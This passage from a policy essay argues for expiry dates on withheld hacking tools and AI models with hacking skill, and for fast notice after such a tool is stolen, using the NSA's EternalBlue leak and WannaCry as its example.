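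Under most procedures, a secret stays secret unless somebody acts. With an expiry date, officials would have to argue for keeping a tool and win approval. At a 2% yearly risk, an agency that keeps a tool for five years has a 9.6% chance of losing it, compared with 2% for one that discloses the flaw or deletes the tool after a year. For a withheld model, the expiry date could move up automatically once an open-weight model had the same skill.

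Some tools will leak anyway, and the makers of the affected software then need to know quickly. The NSA's warning to Microsoft is the best example of this working. Microsoft released a fix about two months before WannaCry, and users who installed it in that time were safe from EternalBlue. However, the Shadow Brokers had published their first samples seven months before the fix. The public still doesn't know exactly when the NSA realised that EternalBlue had been stolen, or how long it then waited to warn Microsoft.

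A law could set a deadline for giving notice, such as three days after an agency or contractor has good reason to suspect a loss. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process requires a quick review once others are known to be exploiting a flaw, but an agency may discover a theft well before then. Intelligence officers would object that early notice ends operations that still depend on the flaw, and that an agency is often unsure what the thief took. But a flaw loses much of its value once a rival has it too, while the danger to the public rises sharply. Uncertainty about what was taken is a reason to warn about everything the thief could have reached.

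After a model is stolen, there is no single company to warn and no patch to write. The government or the developer could still run its remaining copy on the most important software and report every flaw it finds to the software's makers before the thief can exploit it. Either could also warn hospitals and power companies to expect attacks, as it would if a rival had released a similar model. Both steps would require money and staff at very short notice, so a buyout budget should reserve funds for them.
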